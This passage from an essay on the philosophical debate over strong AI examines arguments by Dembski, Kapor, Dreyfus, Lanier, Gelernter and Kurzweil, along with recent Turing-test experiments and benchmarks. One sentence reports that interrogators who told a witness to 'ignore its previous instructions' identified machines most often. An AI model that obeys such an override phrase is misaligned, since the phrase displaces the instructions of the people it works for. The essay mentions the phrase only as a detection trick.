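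The argument also has a weakness in line 1. If every meaningful thing needs an interpreter, the thoughts of Dembski's reader need one too, and so on without end. To stop the regress, he has to say that some things have meaning without anyone to interpret them. He did say so in the chat, where he called intelligence a primitive notion, one that nothing more basic explains. But he then needed to show that brains and computers cannot be among those things, and he assumed this instead of arguing for it.

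The comparison with a book also fails because the states of a brain cause one another and move the body, while a book's pages do nothing until someone picks it up. A reader who comes to a torn page usually notices that something is missing, but people with brain damage often do not. Some patients who are blind insist that they can see, and others lose the ability to understand speech. In these cases the damage seems to affect the reader as well as the text. Dembski could say that the mind is unharmed and has only lost its connection to the world, but he would then need to explain why it forms confident false beliefs about what it sees.

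Even if Dembski's comparison of the brain to a text were good, it would not exclude machines. A reader can understand the same text on parchment or on a screen. If a computer held the same dynamic text as a brain, the question would be whether an intelligence could become connected to it, and Dembski gave no reason why a suitable connection must involve neurons. Turing answered the religious form of this question in 1950. He wrote that it would be presumptuous to say that God could not give a soul to a machine, and that people who built such machines would only be providing homes for souls, as parents do.

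Dembski also objected to the idea that matching brain states with computer states would show that the mind is a computation. Spoken words can be matched with written words, he wrote, but the match does not explain how either communicates anything. This is true of a bare list of correspondences, but a functionalist also requires the computer's states to cause one another as the brain's do. Dembski then gave the example of the composers Mozart and Clementi, who differed greatly in ability even though each could in principle have written down any piece the other might write. Both were human beings, though, so the example shows only that things of the same kind can differ in ability.

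Dembski accepted that a reduction of the first person to patterns might be possible and might even be true, but asked how anyone could know. He also admitted that Kurzweil's forecasts might come true and disappoint him. A year later he was more dismissive. In Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003), he called the forecasts "a pipe dream" and said there was no evidence that consciousness or intelligence had anything to do with computation. Even if he was right about the evidence, that would not show that there is no connection.

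### Which of Dembski's arguments need intelligent design?

Dembski, known as a critic of Darwin, separated his objections to strong AI from intelligent design. He set out Kurzweil's case as seven steps. The first three are that material evolution produced human beings and their minds, that it did so by random variation and natural selection, and that computers can use the same method. The other four are that computers will soon exceed the brain in complexity, that they will then exceed people in ability once suitably programmed, that programming them means giving them the right patterns, and that evolutionary programming and neural networks can find those patterns.

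Dembski rejected the first three steps for the reasons given in his books on design, which biologists overwhelmingly reject. He thought the later steps depended on the first three, and that Kurzweil would therefore be in trouble if intelligent design succeeded. But he meant his argument about the first person, against the later steps, to work "even apart from the success of intelligent design". It does not mention evolution, so a convinced Darwinian could accept it.

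The first-person argument could support intelligent design, though it gets little support in return. If the first person is something more than matter, then no undirected material process could by itself have produced a human mind, and Dembski would have one case for an intelligent cause.

He also overestimated how much Kurzweil's argument depended on evolution. Kurzweil did use evolution as evidence, but a scan of a working brain copies what is there, regardless of how it got there. Someone could believe that a designer made the human brain and still think it is a purely physical organ that people could copy. If intelligent design succeeded, evolutionary programming would look less promising, but the case for brain emulation would not change.

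### Machines without a past

In his First Things essay, Dembski argued from a different feature of machines, which he called the replacement principle. Replacing a part of a machine with a physically indistinguishable one leaves the machine unchanged. The same is true of the whole machine, so a machine and its perfect replica are equivalent, however each came about. Dembski concluded that a machine has no real history, only its present state, including any records it stores.

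He illustrated this with an axe murderer who, just before death, has a stroke that puts his brain into the same state as Mother Teresa's. If people are machines, Dembski thought, nobody could say whether a murderer with a saint's brain was good, given his past. Christian teaching treats spiritual growth as a long and difficult process, which no adjustment of the brain could replace.

The example is a good objection to the view that virtue is only a brain state. But purely physical things also have histories that matter. A banknote printed by a forger is a forgery even if no instrument can tell it from a real one. A materialist can likewise judge the murderer by what he did as well as by what he is like now. The principle does show that a perfect replica would have all the original's abilities, which would help Kurzweil.

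Dembski also cited cases in which people seemed to think well with very little brain. The most striking was a mathematics student with an IQ of 126. The neurologist John Lorber found that the student's layer of brain tissue was about a millimetre thick, where 4.5 centimetres is normal. But fluid that builds up slowly can press brain tissue into a thin layer without destroying most of it, and the scan measured thickness, which is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Taken at face value, the case would show that a brain can work in a very unusual shape, which would lend some support to functionalism.

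Dembski did not want to replace materialism with Descartes's dualism, because he thought dualism could not coherently explain how a spiritual substance could affect matter. He blamed both views for treating matter as completely governed by natural laws. If it is not, a mind could act on a brain. Dembski called the relation of mind and body a problem of ontology, the study of what exists, and not a scientific one. But his proposal makes it partly scientific, because a mind that reads and directs a brain must sometimes make neurons behave differently from what we would expect from physics, and researchers could in principle find this out.

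### Freedom

Jay Richards preferred to argue from free will. In the ISCID chat he said that people directly experience their ability to choose between alternatives, and that this experience is more certain than any theory that denies it. A computer follows algorithms, perhaps with some randomness added. He could easily imagine a machine whose actions were determined or random, but found it very hard to see how a machine could be free.

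If physical law determines what neurons do, or leaves some of it to chance, people face the same difficulty as computers. Richards accepted this in part, saying it is also hard to see how human beings exhibit freedom. His confidence that they do comes from his own experience of choosing, and he could not experience a machine's choices in the same way. Many philosophers also think that acting freely means acting on one's own reasons without compulsion, which a being could do even if physical law determined its actions.

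Kurzweil answered that freedom, like consciousness, is apparent only to the one who has it, and that no outside test would distinguish him from a very accurate simulation of himself. Richards thought people might be able to recognise a free agent intuitively, without being able to say how, and he was willing to apply this ability to machines. He said that if people in 2059 had good reason to think an AI was acting freely, they would have good reason to infer real intelligence, though he would take such freedom as a sign that something more than determinism and randomness was at work. Kurzweil expected people to accept such machines as conscious and responsible for their decisions, but he called this a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one.

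## Can a machine acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words?

There is no agreed test for free will or consciousness, so experiments can do little to settle the arguments of Richards and Dembski. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, raised an objection about what machines could do. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he argued that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, because much of what people know is not in any book. He bet money on this against Kurzweil.

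### What books leave out

Kapor argued roughly as follows:

1. A judge in a Turing test can ask about any part of human experience, including how things look, smell and feel.
2. People learn about these things mainly by living through them, with a body, senses and emotions. Book learning is only "a layer on top of that".
3. Most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot fully put it into words. So it is not in books.
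4. A computer has no body, senses or feelings, and Kurzweil planned to give it knowledge by having it read scanned books.
5. So it would lack knowledge that every person has, and a clever judge who looked for the gap would find it.

Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on remembering facts. IBM's Watson did win *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Kapor thought a machine that had read a whole library would be as easy to tell from an ordinary person as an "idiot savant" is.

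He wavered between two claims. He mostly argued that success by 2029 was unlikely, and he granted that it was not impossible for computers to show creativity. But he also wrote that the problem lay in what the computer "does not know and cannot know". Only this second claim is about what is possible in principle, and his argument supports it only for a computer that learns from print alone, not for a robot that grows up among people.

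Kapor also doubted that thinking is only information processing, since hormones regulate emotion and emotion shapes thought. He expected scientists to stop comparing the brain to a computer, as they had stopped comparing it to a telephone switchboard. His other example of such a metaphor, the heart as a pump, is a poor one because the heart is literally a pump.

### Dreyfus against rules

Kapor's essay does not mention Hubert Dreyfus, but its main idea had entered the debate about AI largely through him. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had written about tacit knowledge in the 1950s, with examples such as the cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot say how. Dreyfus turned the idea against AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI researchers at the time were trying to write down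 facts and rules for a program to follow. Dreyfus's main argument against this method can be put in five lines:

1. Any rule for acting sensibly has exceptions. A driver should stop at a red light, but perhaps not when an ambulance behind needs to get through.
2. Another rule could cover the exception, but that rule would have exceptions too.
3. So people who act sensibly must at some point respond to a situation without consulting a rule.
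4. They can do this because their bodies, needs and shared customs make some features of the situation matter to them and others not.
5. A program that has only facts and rules lacks this sense of what matters, so it will fail outside narrow, artificial settings.

Turing had answered a similar argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", from laws of behaviour, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour. A program could imitate those laws without containing any rules of conduct. Neural networks work in much this way. Their programs consist of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and nobody has to write instructions for particular cases such as ambulances.

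Dreyfus could accept Turing's point because, despite the title of his book, he did not claim that human-level AI was impossible in principle. He allowed in 1972 that a digital computer might in theory reproduce a person's behaviour by calculating the physics of the brain, though he thought the calculation was hopelessly large. In the 1980s he and his brother Stuart found neural networks more promising than rules, which he was confident would fail. He still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs.

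Dreyfus was largely right about the method. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, complained in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", according to an essay in The New Atlantis that was itself sceptical about AI. Minsky said researchers had to start again for every new kind of problem because their programs "didn't accumulate common-sense knowledge". Douglas Lenat's company Cycorp was still trying to give a computer common sense by supplying it with enough facts about the world. Raj Reddy, a former president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, retorted that a book on what humans can't do would be at least as long as Dreyfus's. Reddy was probably right, but Dreyfus was asking how people manage the things they do well, and their failures do not explain that.

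### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed that expert systems, programs built from the written-down rules of human specialists, were severely limited. He thought a lot of criticism of AI was aimed at this approach. He held that human intelligence depends mainly on recognising patterns, and that future machines would recognise them by methods borrowed from the brain.

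Kurzweil found Kapor's point about learning from experience the most compelling. He answered that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and could learn by dealing with people directly and by observing a great deal of human interaction over the web. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as thinking, and said that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do. But he saw no reason why researchers could not work out how it happens. He was not worried about hormones, because the system that controls them is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information.

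Kapor had also listed consciousness among the things a computer lacks. Kurzweil replied that the Turing test measures performance, so the relevant question was whether a machine could do what conscious people do, such as reflect on themselves. He thought a machine could build a model of itself as people do, whether or not it had conscious experience.

Kurzweil admitted that a machine would be at a disadvantage because it would have to invent a human past, and a made-up history is harder to defend than a real one. He inferred that a machine would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass for one. If so, failing the test is even weaker evidence against human-level ability than it first appears.

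His answer to Kapor's strongest argument therefore relied on machines with bodies, which mostly did not yet exist. He later put more weight on machines learning by reading. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he expected a large language model to pass the test, though it would have to be more capable than the models of the time.

### The terms of the bet

The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake, and the winner's chosen charity receives the money. The rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than those of the usual competitions:

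1. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils", people who compete with the computer to seem human. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their deputies, each have a seat and agree on a third member.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The computer and the foils may all lie about their lives.
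3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

The computer must meet both of the last two conditions. If the judges rank it 2, 3 and 4, its median is 3, and it meets the ranking condition as long as two of the foils have medians of 3 or less. This is demanding for a single trial. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it only somewhat more than half the time. Kurzweil and Kapor provided for at least three trials in each session but did not say how many the computer has to pass.

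They also barred from competing any human with technological or genetic enhancements by the standards of 2001, and any computer containing living neurons. The computer may contain artificial emulations of neurons, so a brain emulation would be eligible.

The length of the interviews matters because weak programs have done well in short ones. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in agreeing, but he tried the program, found it unconvincing and published the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

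### Fifteen minutes and two hours

The claims have since become much harder to dismiss. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) reported experiments whose first results they had released in 2025. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, played about a thousand games. Games lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages.

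Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent of cases, about as often as if they had guessed. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23 per cent, which shows that they were not guessing throughout.

Both models were told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without this persona, the share of tests in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human fell to 36 per cent, and LLaMa's share fell to 38 per cent. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

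Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants. Interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. In the five-minute games, online participants had chosen LLaMa 65 per cent of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that interrogators do better with more time. Nobody knows what the results would be for two-hour games.

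Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran longer games in Finnish. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, because its training data contains much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They gave the model the description of the experiment that human players received and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. In their final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The newer model therefore seems to have done what Bergen thought the earlier ones could not do well.

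| | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both at once | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and online participants | 36 volunteers, who also answered questions |
| Human competitors | Three | One | One |
| To pass | Convince two judges and rank as high as two humans | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance |

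The Finnish result is uncertain because it comes from only 36 games. Judges who could pick out the human about 65 per cent of the time might well have produced it by bad luck. The questioning was also less thorough than the length of the games suggests, because players had to answer questions as well as ask them, and a typical judge asked only five.

None of these experiments settles the bet. The judges spent much less time questioning the machine than Kurzweil and Kapor required, and they were not chosen for their skill. Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of an hour or more, expert judges, prizes for correct answers and practice with feedback. They found no sign that interrogators who knew more about language models did better, but those interrogators were not necessarily experts. The interrogators who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were right most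 often. A judge who had two hours and cared about their reputation would probably try all such tricks.

Fooling people for five minutes also does not, alone, show that the models have met Turing's own standard. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes come from Turing's forecast about the year 2000. For the game itself, he set no time limit and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man pretended to be a woman.

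The experiments all used text, as the bet does. Machines seem to have more trouble with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified about 73 per cent of recorded spoken dialogues correctly.

The bet appears still to be open in October 2026, and neither man seems to have claimed victory. In La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, Kurzweil still gives 2029 as the date, although he now thinks it may be conservative. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and the combined forecast of the 525 who answered gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

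### Is tacit knowledge in the books after all?

Whoever wins, the experiments have already weakened line 3 of Kapor's argument. People's writing can show knowledge that they cannot state, whereas Kapor inferred that such knowledge would be missing from it. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. A program that learns from millions of such phrases can pick up the order without being given the rule. Similarly, someone who writes about a hangover or a funeral reveals more about it than they could explain, and a model is trained on thousands of such accounts.

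Kapor expected judges to expose a machine by asking about human experience. In their experiments, Jones and Bergen found that such questions were among the least effective. They suggest that models can easily imitate the answers because so many people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their face.

Research on people gives another reason to expect this. Sociologists use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk like a member of a group without being able to do what its members do, as a sports journalist who has never competed may be able to. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes how Harry Collins and his colleagues began testing for it in 2004 with imitation games. In one game, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal vision had great difficulty telling who was pretending. The colour-blind players had never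 seen the difference between red and green, but they had spent their lives among people who talked about it.

This example supports Kapor in one respect, because the colour-blind players had bodies and had learned to talk by living with other people. Language models show that a great deal of written text can replace some of that experience, though perhaps not all of it. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In their own experiment, judges did a little better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings. They did much worse than chance when they relied on style, because the model wrote convincing slang and the judges took slang as a sign of a human.

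So a determined judge may find gaps, possibly where Kapor expected them. But climbers do write about fear, and the gaps could shrink as models improve or learn from climbers' conversations. To show that some knowledge can never reach a machine through text, Kapor would need an example of knowledge that affects what people say but leaves no pattern in anything they have said or written, and such an example is hard to think of.

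Dreyfus was right that skill does not come from written rules. People cannot learn to ride a bicycle just by reading, for example. But Kurzweil was also right that machines could have bodies, and a machine does not have to learn physical skills from text. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone had beaten three champion pilots in races. It had learned to fly mostly by trial and error in a simulator, without anyone having to put a pilot's skill into words.

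### Dembski's four examples

In his 2002 reply to Kurzweil, Dembski listed four things he had not seen neural networks or evolutionary computation do: solve the frame problem, understand language above the level of a three-year-old, compose a Chopin prelude, and invent complex devices that work only if every part is in place. He offered the list as a reason to doubt that intelligence is a form of computation, but did not claim to have proved that these methods would never succeed.

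Language is the clearest case. GPT-5 persuaded adults for fifteen minutes that they were talking to another adult, which a three-year-old could not do. It also does far better than a small child on any ordinary test of reading or conversation. Searle's followers would say that the model understands nothing, but Dembski was comparing abilities rather than understanding.

By 2002, programs had come closer to matching human composers than Dembski seems to have known. In the 1990s the composer David Cope's program, EMI, wrote mazurkas in Chopin's style by recombining elements of his works. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who admired Chopin and disliked the result, reported that many trained musicians mistook one of them for genuine Chopin. In a survey that the streaming service Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 per cent of listeners failed to tell computer-generated songs from human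 ones.

Dembski had asked for preludes "from scratch, not just by copying them", and he might say that such programs only rearrange what people wrote. But a music student who writes a prelude in Chopin's style has also studied Chopin, so learning from examples cannot disqualify a machine. If Dembski meant a prelude as good as Chopin's, the standard is much higher, and no program has yet written a piano piece with a lasting place in concert programmes. The same is true of almost everyone, and nobody concludes from this that their minds work differently from Chopin's.

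The third example, devices with many interdependent parts, is a standard one in arguments for intelligent design. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used a language model trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Such a virus has about eleven genes that have to work together. The researchers built and tested about 300 designs, and sixteen produced working viruses, some of which outcompeted the natural virus used as the model's template. A program produced these designs, even if, as Dembski could reasonably object, its design skill came from nature's examples and from the researchers, who chose the template and set the goals.

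The frame problem is harder to assess because the name covers two problems. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the first, a difficulty in logic, in 1969. If a robot moves a cup, a program that reasons from explicit statements also needs statements saying that the walls stay where they are and that the cup keeps its colour. Stating everything that does not change would take far too long. Logicians had workable solutions by the 1990s. Philosophers used the name for a wider problem, closer to the one Dreyfus raised, of how anyone determines which of the countless things they know are relevant to what they are doing.

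A program can solve the narrow problem completely, but success at the wider one is a matter of degree. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of the wider problem with small video games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best models scored under 1 per cent when it appeared in March 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty was deciding what to remember. Landgrebe and Smith would add that success in a closed game shows little about how a program would perform outside it.

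An experiment from July 2026 supports their caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human scientists had already addressed in unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who wrote those papers rejected both results. Good researchers often cannot say how they recognise a worthwhile result, so this ability may be the kind of tacit skill that Dreyfus and Kapor had in mind. Two cases are too few to show that agents cannot learn it, and people's papers also get rejected.

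So Dembski's list gives little support to his doubt today. Programs clearly do one of the four things and do the others at least in part. Most of this progress came from the methods he found disappointing, since all the recent systems on this list are neural networks.

### What a machine's success can refute

A single computer that does a task refutes the claim that no computer can do it. A computer's failure doesn't prove the claim, because the next computer may succeed. Someone who cited the scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as evidence of a permanent limit would have had to withdraw the argument within six months. People who defend a limit can avoid this only by saying in advance what would count as success. Kapor did so when he agreed to the rules of the bet, which makes his position more useful than many that sound stronger.

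Even if a computer passed under the rules in 2029, the question of whether it has experience would remain open. Kapor held that computers have no experience and that a computer without human experience cannot fool a smart judge. He would have to give up one of these beliefs and accept either that a machine without experience can talk as if it had some, or that this machine has experience after all. He could not use the transcripts to decide, because they would read the same either way.

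## Who has to prove what?

If a machine's transcripts would read the same whether or not it had experience, more transcripts will not settle whether it does. People then tend to argue about which side has the burden of proof, the duty to give reasons for a claim. If that side gives none, nobody has to accept its claim. In a criminal trial, the law places this burden on the prosecution. No such rule governed the debate over strong AI, and most participants thought the other side had more to prove.

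In his 1950 paper, Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. If he had, he said, he would not have taken such trouble to point out the mistakes in opposing views. He offered his forecast as a conjecture, and thought conjectures helped research and did no harm as long as nobody confused them with proved facts. He also suggested why so many people felt sure that machines could not think. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly and each useless outside one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that.

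Searle had admitted that he could not prove computers were not conscious, but he still called the idea that they were conscious "out of the question." Kurzweil replied that Searle was merely declaring his conclusion. Searle had a neurobiological reason, but it shows only that people had no grounds to expect a computer to be conscious, which is a weaker claim than saying the idea is out of the question.

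### Lanier's circle of empathy

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, declined to offer a proof. His *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", a set of beliefs that includes the view that people are only patterns of information. He reported that most of his colleagues assumed computers could be sentient and considered the argument over. He compared attempts to prove this with attempts to prove that God exists, and expected a new Kant to show one day that they were futile.

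He asked instead where each person should draw a "circle of empathy" around the beings that deserve respect and rights. He thought reason could not fully settle where to draw it, so everyone had to rely partly on faith. He left computers outside his own circle.

Lanier also had a practical reason. People who believe in AI, he argued, put up with bad software and make themselves stupid so that the software will seem clever. For example, Americans borrowed money they did not need because the programs that calculated their credit ratings rewarded borrowing. If a judge can't tell a computer from a person, either one may have become more like the other.

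Kurzweil answered Lanier in 2001 in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle, since computers could already emulate single neurons and clusters of them in detail. He quoted Rodney Brooks, who had called Lanier "a closet Searlean", and complained that Lanier, like Searle, "just assumes his conclusion".

The charge is only half fair. Someone who openly says that a choice rests on faith has not disguised an assumption as a result. But Lanier also wrote that the whole enterprise of AI was based on an intellectual mistake, and that claim needed an argument. His practical reason is not enough, because a belief can encourage bad software and still be true. Kurzweil's question also rests on an assumption, which Lanier doubted, that whatever an emulated neuron preserves is what qualifies a being for the circle.

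Kurzweil had a better complaint about critics who judge AI by what it can do. He wrote that once a program succeeds at something, people stop calling it AI and treat it as a useful technique, so a sceptic can always point to what remains undone. This is a good reason to ask sceptics to say in advance which tasks would count, as Kapor did. It does not affect Lanier's doubt about experience, which never depended on which tasks a program could do.

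### "That is all there is"

Brooks soon faced a similar charge himself. In his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines* he wrote that people are "nothing more than a highly ordered collection of biomolecules", and differ from his walking robot Genghis in quantity but not in quality. Stephen Talbott, who edited a technology newsletter for the Nature Institute, reviewed the book under the same title (Talbott 2003). He objected that Brooks had to demonstrate this "rather than simply assert" it. He also called Brooks's statement about molecular interactions, "that is all there is", an argument from ignorance.

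Talbott argued that if the lowest level of nature explains everything above it, Brooks should start with quantum physics, where Talbott thought nobody could find anything like a machine. Physicists do not even know whether they have reached the lowest level. If Brooks preferred to start higher up, with molecules, Talbott asked why he should not start instead with the living organism, or with consciousness.

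Part of this objection depends on what a machine is. If a machine must have definite parts that push one another, quantum physics does not describe one. But if any built system that works by physical law is a machine, it does not matter how strange the laws are. Engineers also explain a steam engine by heat and pressure without knowing the most fundamental physics, and nobody thinks their choice of that level of explanation is arbitrary. Talbott was still right that "that is all there is" is a claim to completeness. Biologists have explained a great deal about life in terms of molecules, but it doesn't follow that they will explain everything that way. Brooks could have said only that nobody had found anything else at work, which is much easier to support.

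Brooks was less dogmatic in *Beyond Computation* (2002), where he observed that computer models of living systems were not as robust or rich as the real ones, and wrote, "Maybe we're missing something". This is consistent with his book, because someone can be certain that organisms are entirely physical and still doubt that computation captures what they do. Such a person accepts claim 1, that some built system could match human cognition, but leaves open claim 2, about digital computers.

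Brooks, Talbott and Lanier each tried to explain an opposing view by the motives of those who held it. Brooks thought that Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, denied that people are machines because he found the idea too frightening. Talbott suggested, with some admitted mischief, that people who call everyone a "mere machine" have lost touch with part of their own minds. Lanier wondered whether Turing argued for machine sentience to escape from his sexuality and mortality during his court-imposed hormone treatment, but Turing published his paper in 1950, two years before that treatment. Even a correct guess about people's motives would not show that their view is wrong.

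### "You've got to show me"

David Gelernter and Kurzweil discussed the burden of proof most directly, in the 2006 MIT debate that KurzweilAI published as a transcript. Gelernter thought software might well simulate the whole range of human thought, from focused analysis to dreaming, if researchers tried. He also thought people might build a conscious machine, but he considered it "virtually impossible" to build one out of software.

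Gelernter's reason resembled the Chinese room argument. Anyone can separate a program from the computer and carry it out by hand. He could imagine doing this with any program without creating a new consciousness, and he could not see where such a consciousness would be. He admitted that imagining something does not make it so, and that he did not know what would happen if he followed billions of pages of instructions. But he had no reason to expect consciousness to appear, and he called the claim that it would "completely arbitrary".

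Kurzweil had said that consciousness emerges from complexity, and that future machines would have it because they would be massively parallel, like a brain with its 100 trillion connections. Gelernter answered that a single old PC can do whatever a billion processors can do together, only more slowly. If only the program matters, the extra processors cannot produce the mind. Kurzweil could have replied that the physical arrangement of the processors matters too, but then he would have had to give up claim 4, that running a program is enough, and defend only claim 3, that a digital computer could be conscious.

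Gelernter compared artificial consciousness with ultramarine, a blue pigment that painters could once get only by grinding up lapis lazuli, at great expense. No law guaranteed another source. French chemists eventually found one, but he thought nobody had been entitled to assume beforehand that one existed. He said the same about whether there is a way to make consciousness from anything except living tissue: "If you think there is, you've got to show me."

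The history of ultramarine is more encouraging than Gelernter made it sound. Chemists succeeded in making it artificially in the 1820s, not late in the century as he thought. They already had evidence that this was possible, because a blue substance had turned up in a French soda furnace in 1814 and analysis showed that it closely resembled the natural pigment. Nobody can compare a machine's experience with a person's the way chemists could compare the two blues, so it is hard to say what Gelernter wanted Kurzweil to show him.

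Kurzweil accepted the burden of proving that machines could behave as people do, but not that they could have subjective experience. As evidence on behaviour, he pointed to computer models of about twenty brain regions, some of which scored much as people do on the same tests, and predicted models of all the regions within twenty years. He said that no detector of consciousness could work without philosophical assumptions, so the question of subjective experience was outside science. His own philosophical position was that he would accept a machine as conscious if it seemed so. He predicted that everyone else would come to agree, partly because the machines would get angry if people didn't.

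Gelernter wanted much more than convincing behaviour. He said he would not believe Kurzweil understood the human mind until Kurzweil could explain what consciousness is and how the brain creates it. This is a reasonable demand of a theory of the mind, but a very strict one of somebody who only says a machine might be conscious, since Gelernter believed other people were conscious without such an explanation.

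Brooks, the moderator, asked what would convince Gelernter that a digital computer could be conscious, and what would convince Kurzweil that it could not. Kurzweil talked about modelling neurotransmitters until Brooks told him that he had not answered. Gelernter said that he would continue "in exactly the same spirit, by not answering", because he knew of no general test. He was candid, but this undermines his demand, because it is fair to tell an opponent "you've got to show me" only if something would count as showing it.

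Gelernter could suggest only one test for a mind, which he called relevant similarity. People assume that creatures like themselves have minds. Kurzweil replied that a detailed model of a human brain would be more like a person than an animal is. Gelernter answered that he attributes a mind even to an unconscious person, because he can see that the person is a creature like him. Neither man could say which similarities are relevant, so they could not settle whether a brain model is similar enough.

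### Three kinds of possibility

Defenders of AI often say that no one has shown it to be impossible. How much this proves depends on what "possible" means:

- Something is possible for all anyone knows if nothing that people know rules it out.
- It is possible under the laws of nature if those laws do not exclude it, whether or not anyone has discovered them.
- It is feasible if people could actually do it with the time, money and materials available to them.

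The thousandth decimal digit of π is 9 and could not have been anything else, though for all most people know, it might be 3. A life-size copy of the Great Pyramid in solid gold would break no law of nature, but it is not feasible, because people have not mined nearly enough gold.

If no one has shown that something is impossible, it follows only that, for all anyone knows, it is possible. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on for all higher powers of positive whole numbers. For more than 350 years mathematicians failed to prove the general claim, so anyone could correctly say that such sums had not all been shown to be impossible. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that they had been impossible all along.

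Answering every objection, as Turing tried to do, does not quite show that strong AI is possible in principle. A defender also needs a reason to think that no undiscovered barrier exists.

Those who say "it is impossible" have to support a claim about every machine that anyone could ever build. Those who say "it will happen" have even more to show in some respects, since strong AI must be possible and feasible, and people must choose to build it. Kurzweil did not keep these claims separate in the debate. He argued that it was possible because one could in theory model a brain neuron by neuron, but he also gave dates for when it would happen. Gelernter reminded him that steady improvement does not guarantee reaching any particular goal.

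"It is not ruled out" needs much less support. If it means that no barrier is known, a careful check of the known arguments is enough. But someone may defend this modest claim and then use it as though they had established one of the others.

### How much failed proofs count

Failed attempts to prove strong AI impossible are still evidence against a barrier. This evidence is stronger the more likely the attempts were to succeed if a barrier existed. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

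Suppose that someone starts out 50 per cent confident that a barrier exists. Five independent attempts to find it then fail. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of finding a real barrier, the chance that all five would miss it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent. If there is no barrier, all five are bound to fail. So the person's confidence should become:

(0.5 × 0.33) ÷ (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.25

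Confidence that there is a barrier to strong AI falls from 50 to about 25 per cent after five failed attempts to find one. If each attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of finding a real barrier, all five would miss it about 77 per cent of the time. Confidence would then fall only to about 44 per cent, and it would take 22 failures to bring it down to 25.

The result also depends on how confident somebody was at the start. Somebody who was 90 per cent sure of a barrier would still be about 75 per cent sure after the five failures in the first case. The attempts may also not be independent. Lucas and Penrose both built on Gödel's theorem, so whatever prevented one of them from finding a barrier there might well have prevented the other. If the five attempts counted as only two independent ones, confidence would fall from 50 to about 39 per cent.

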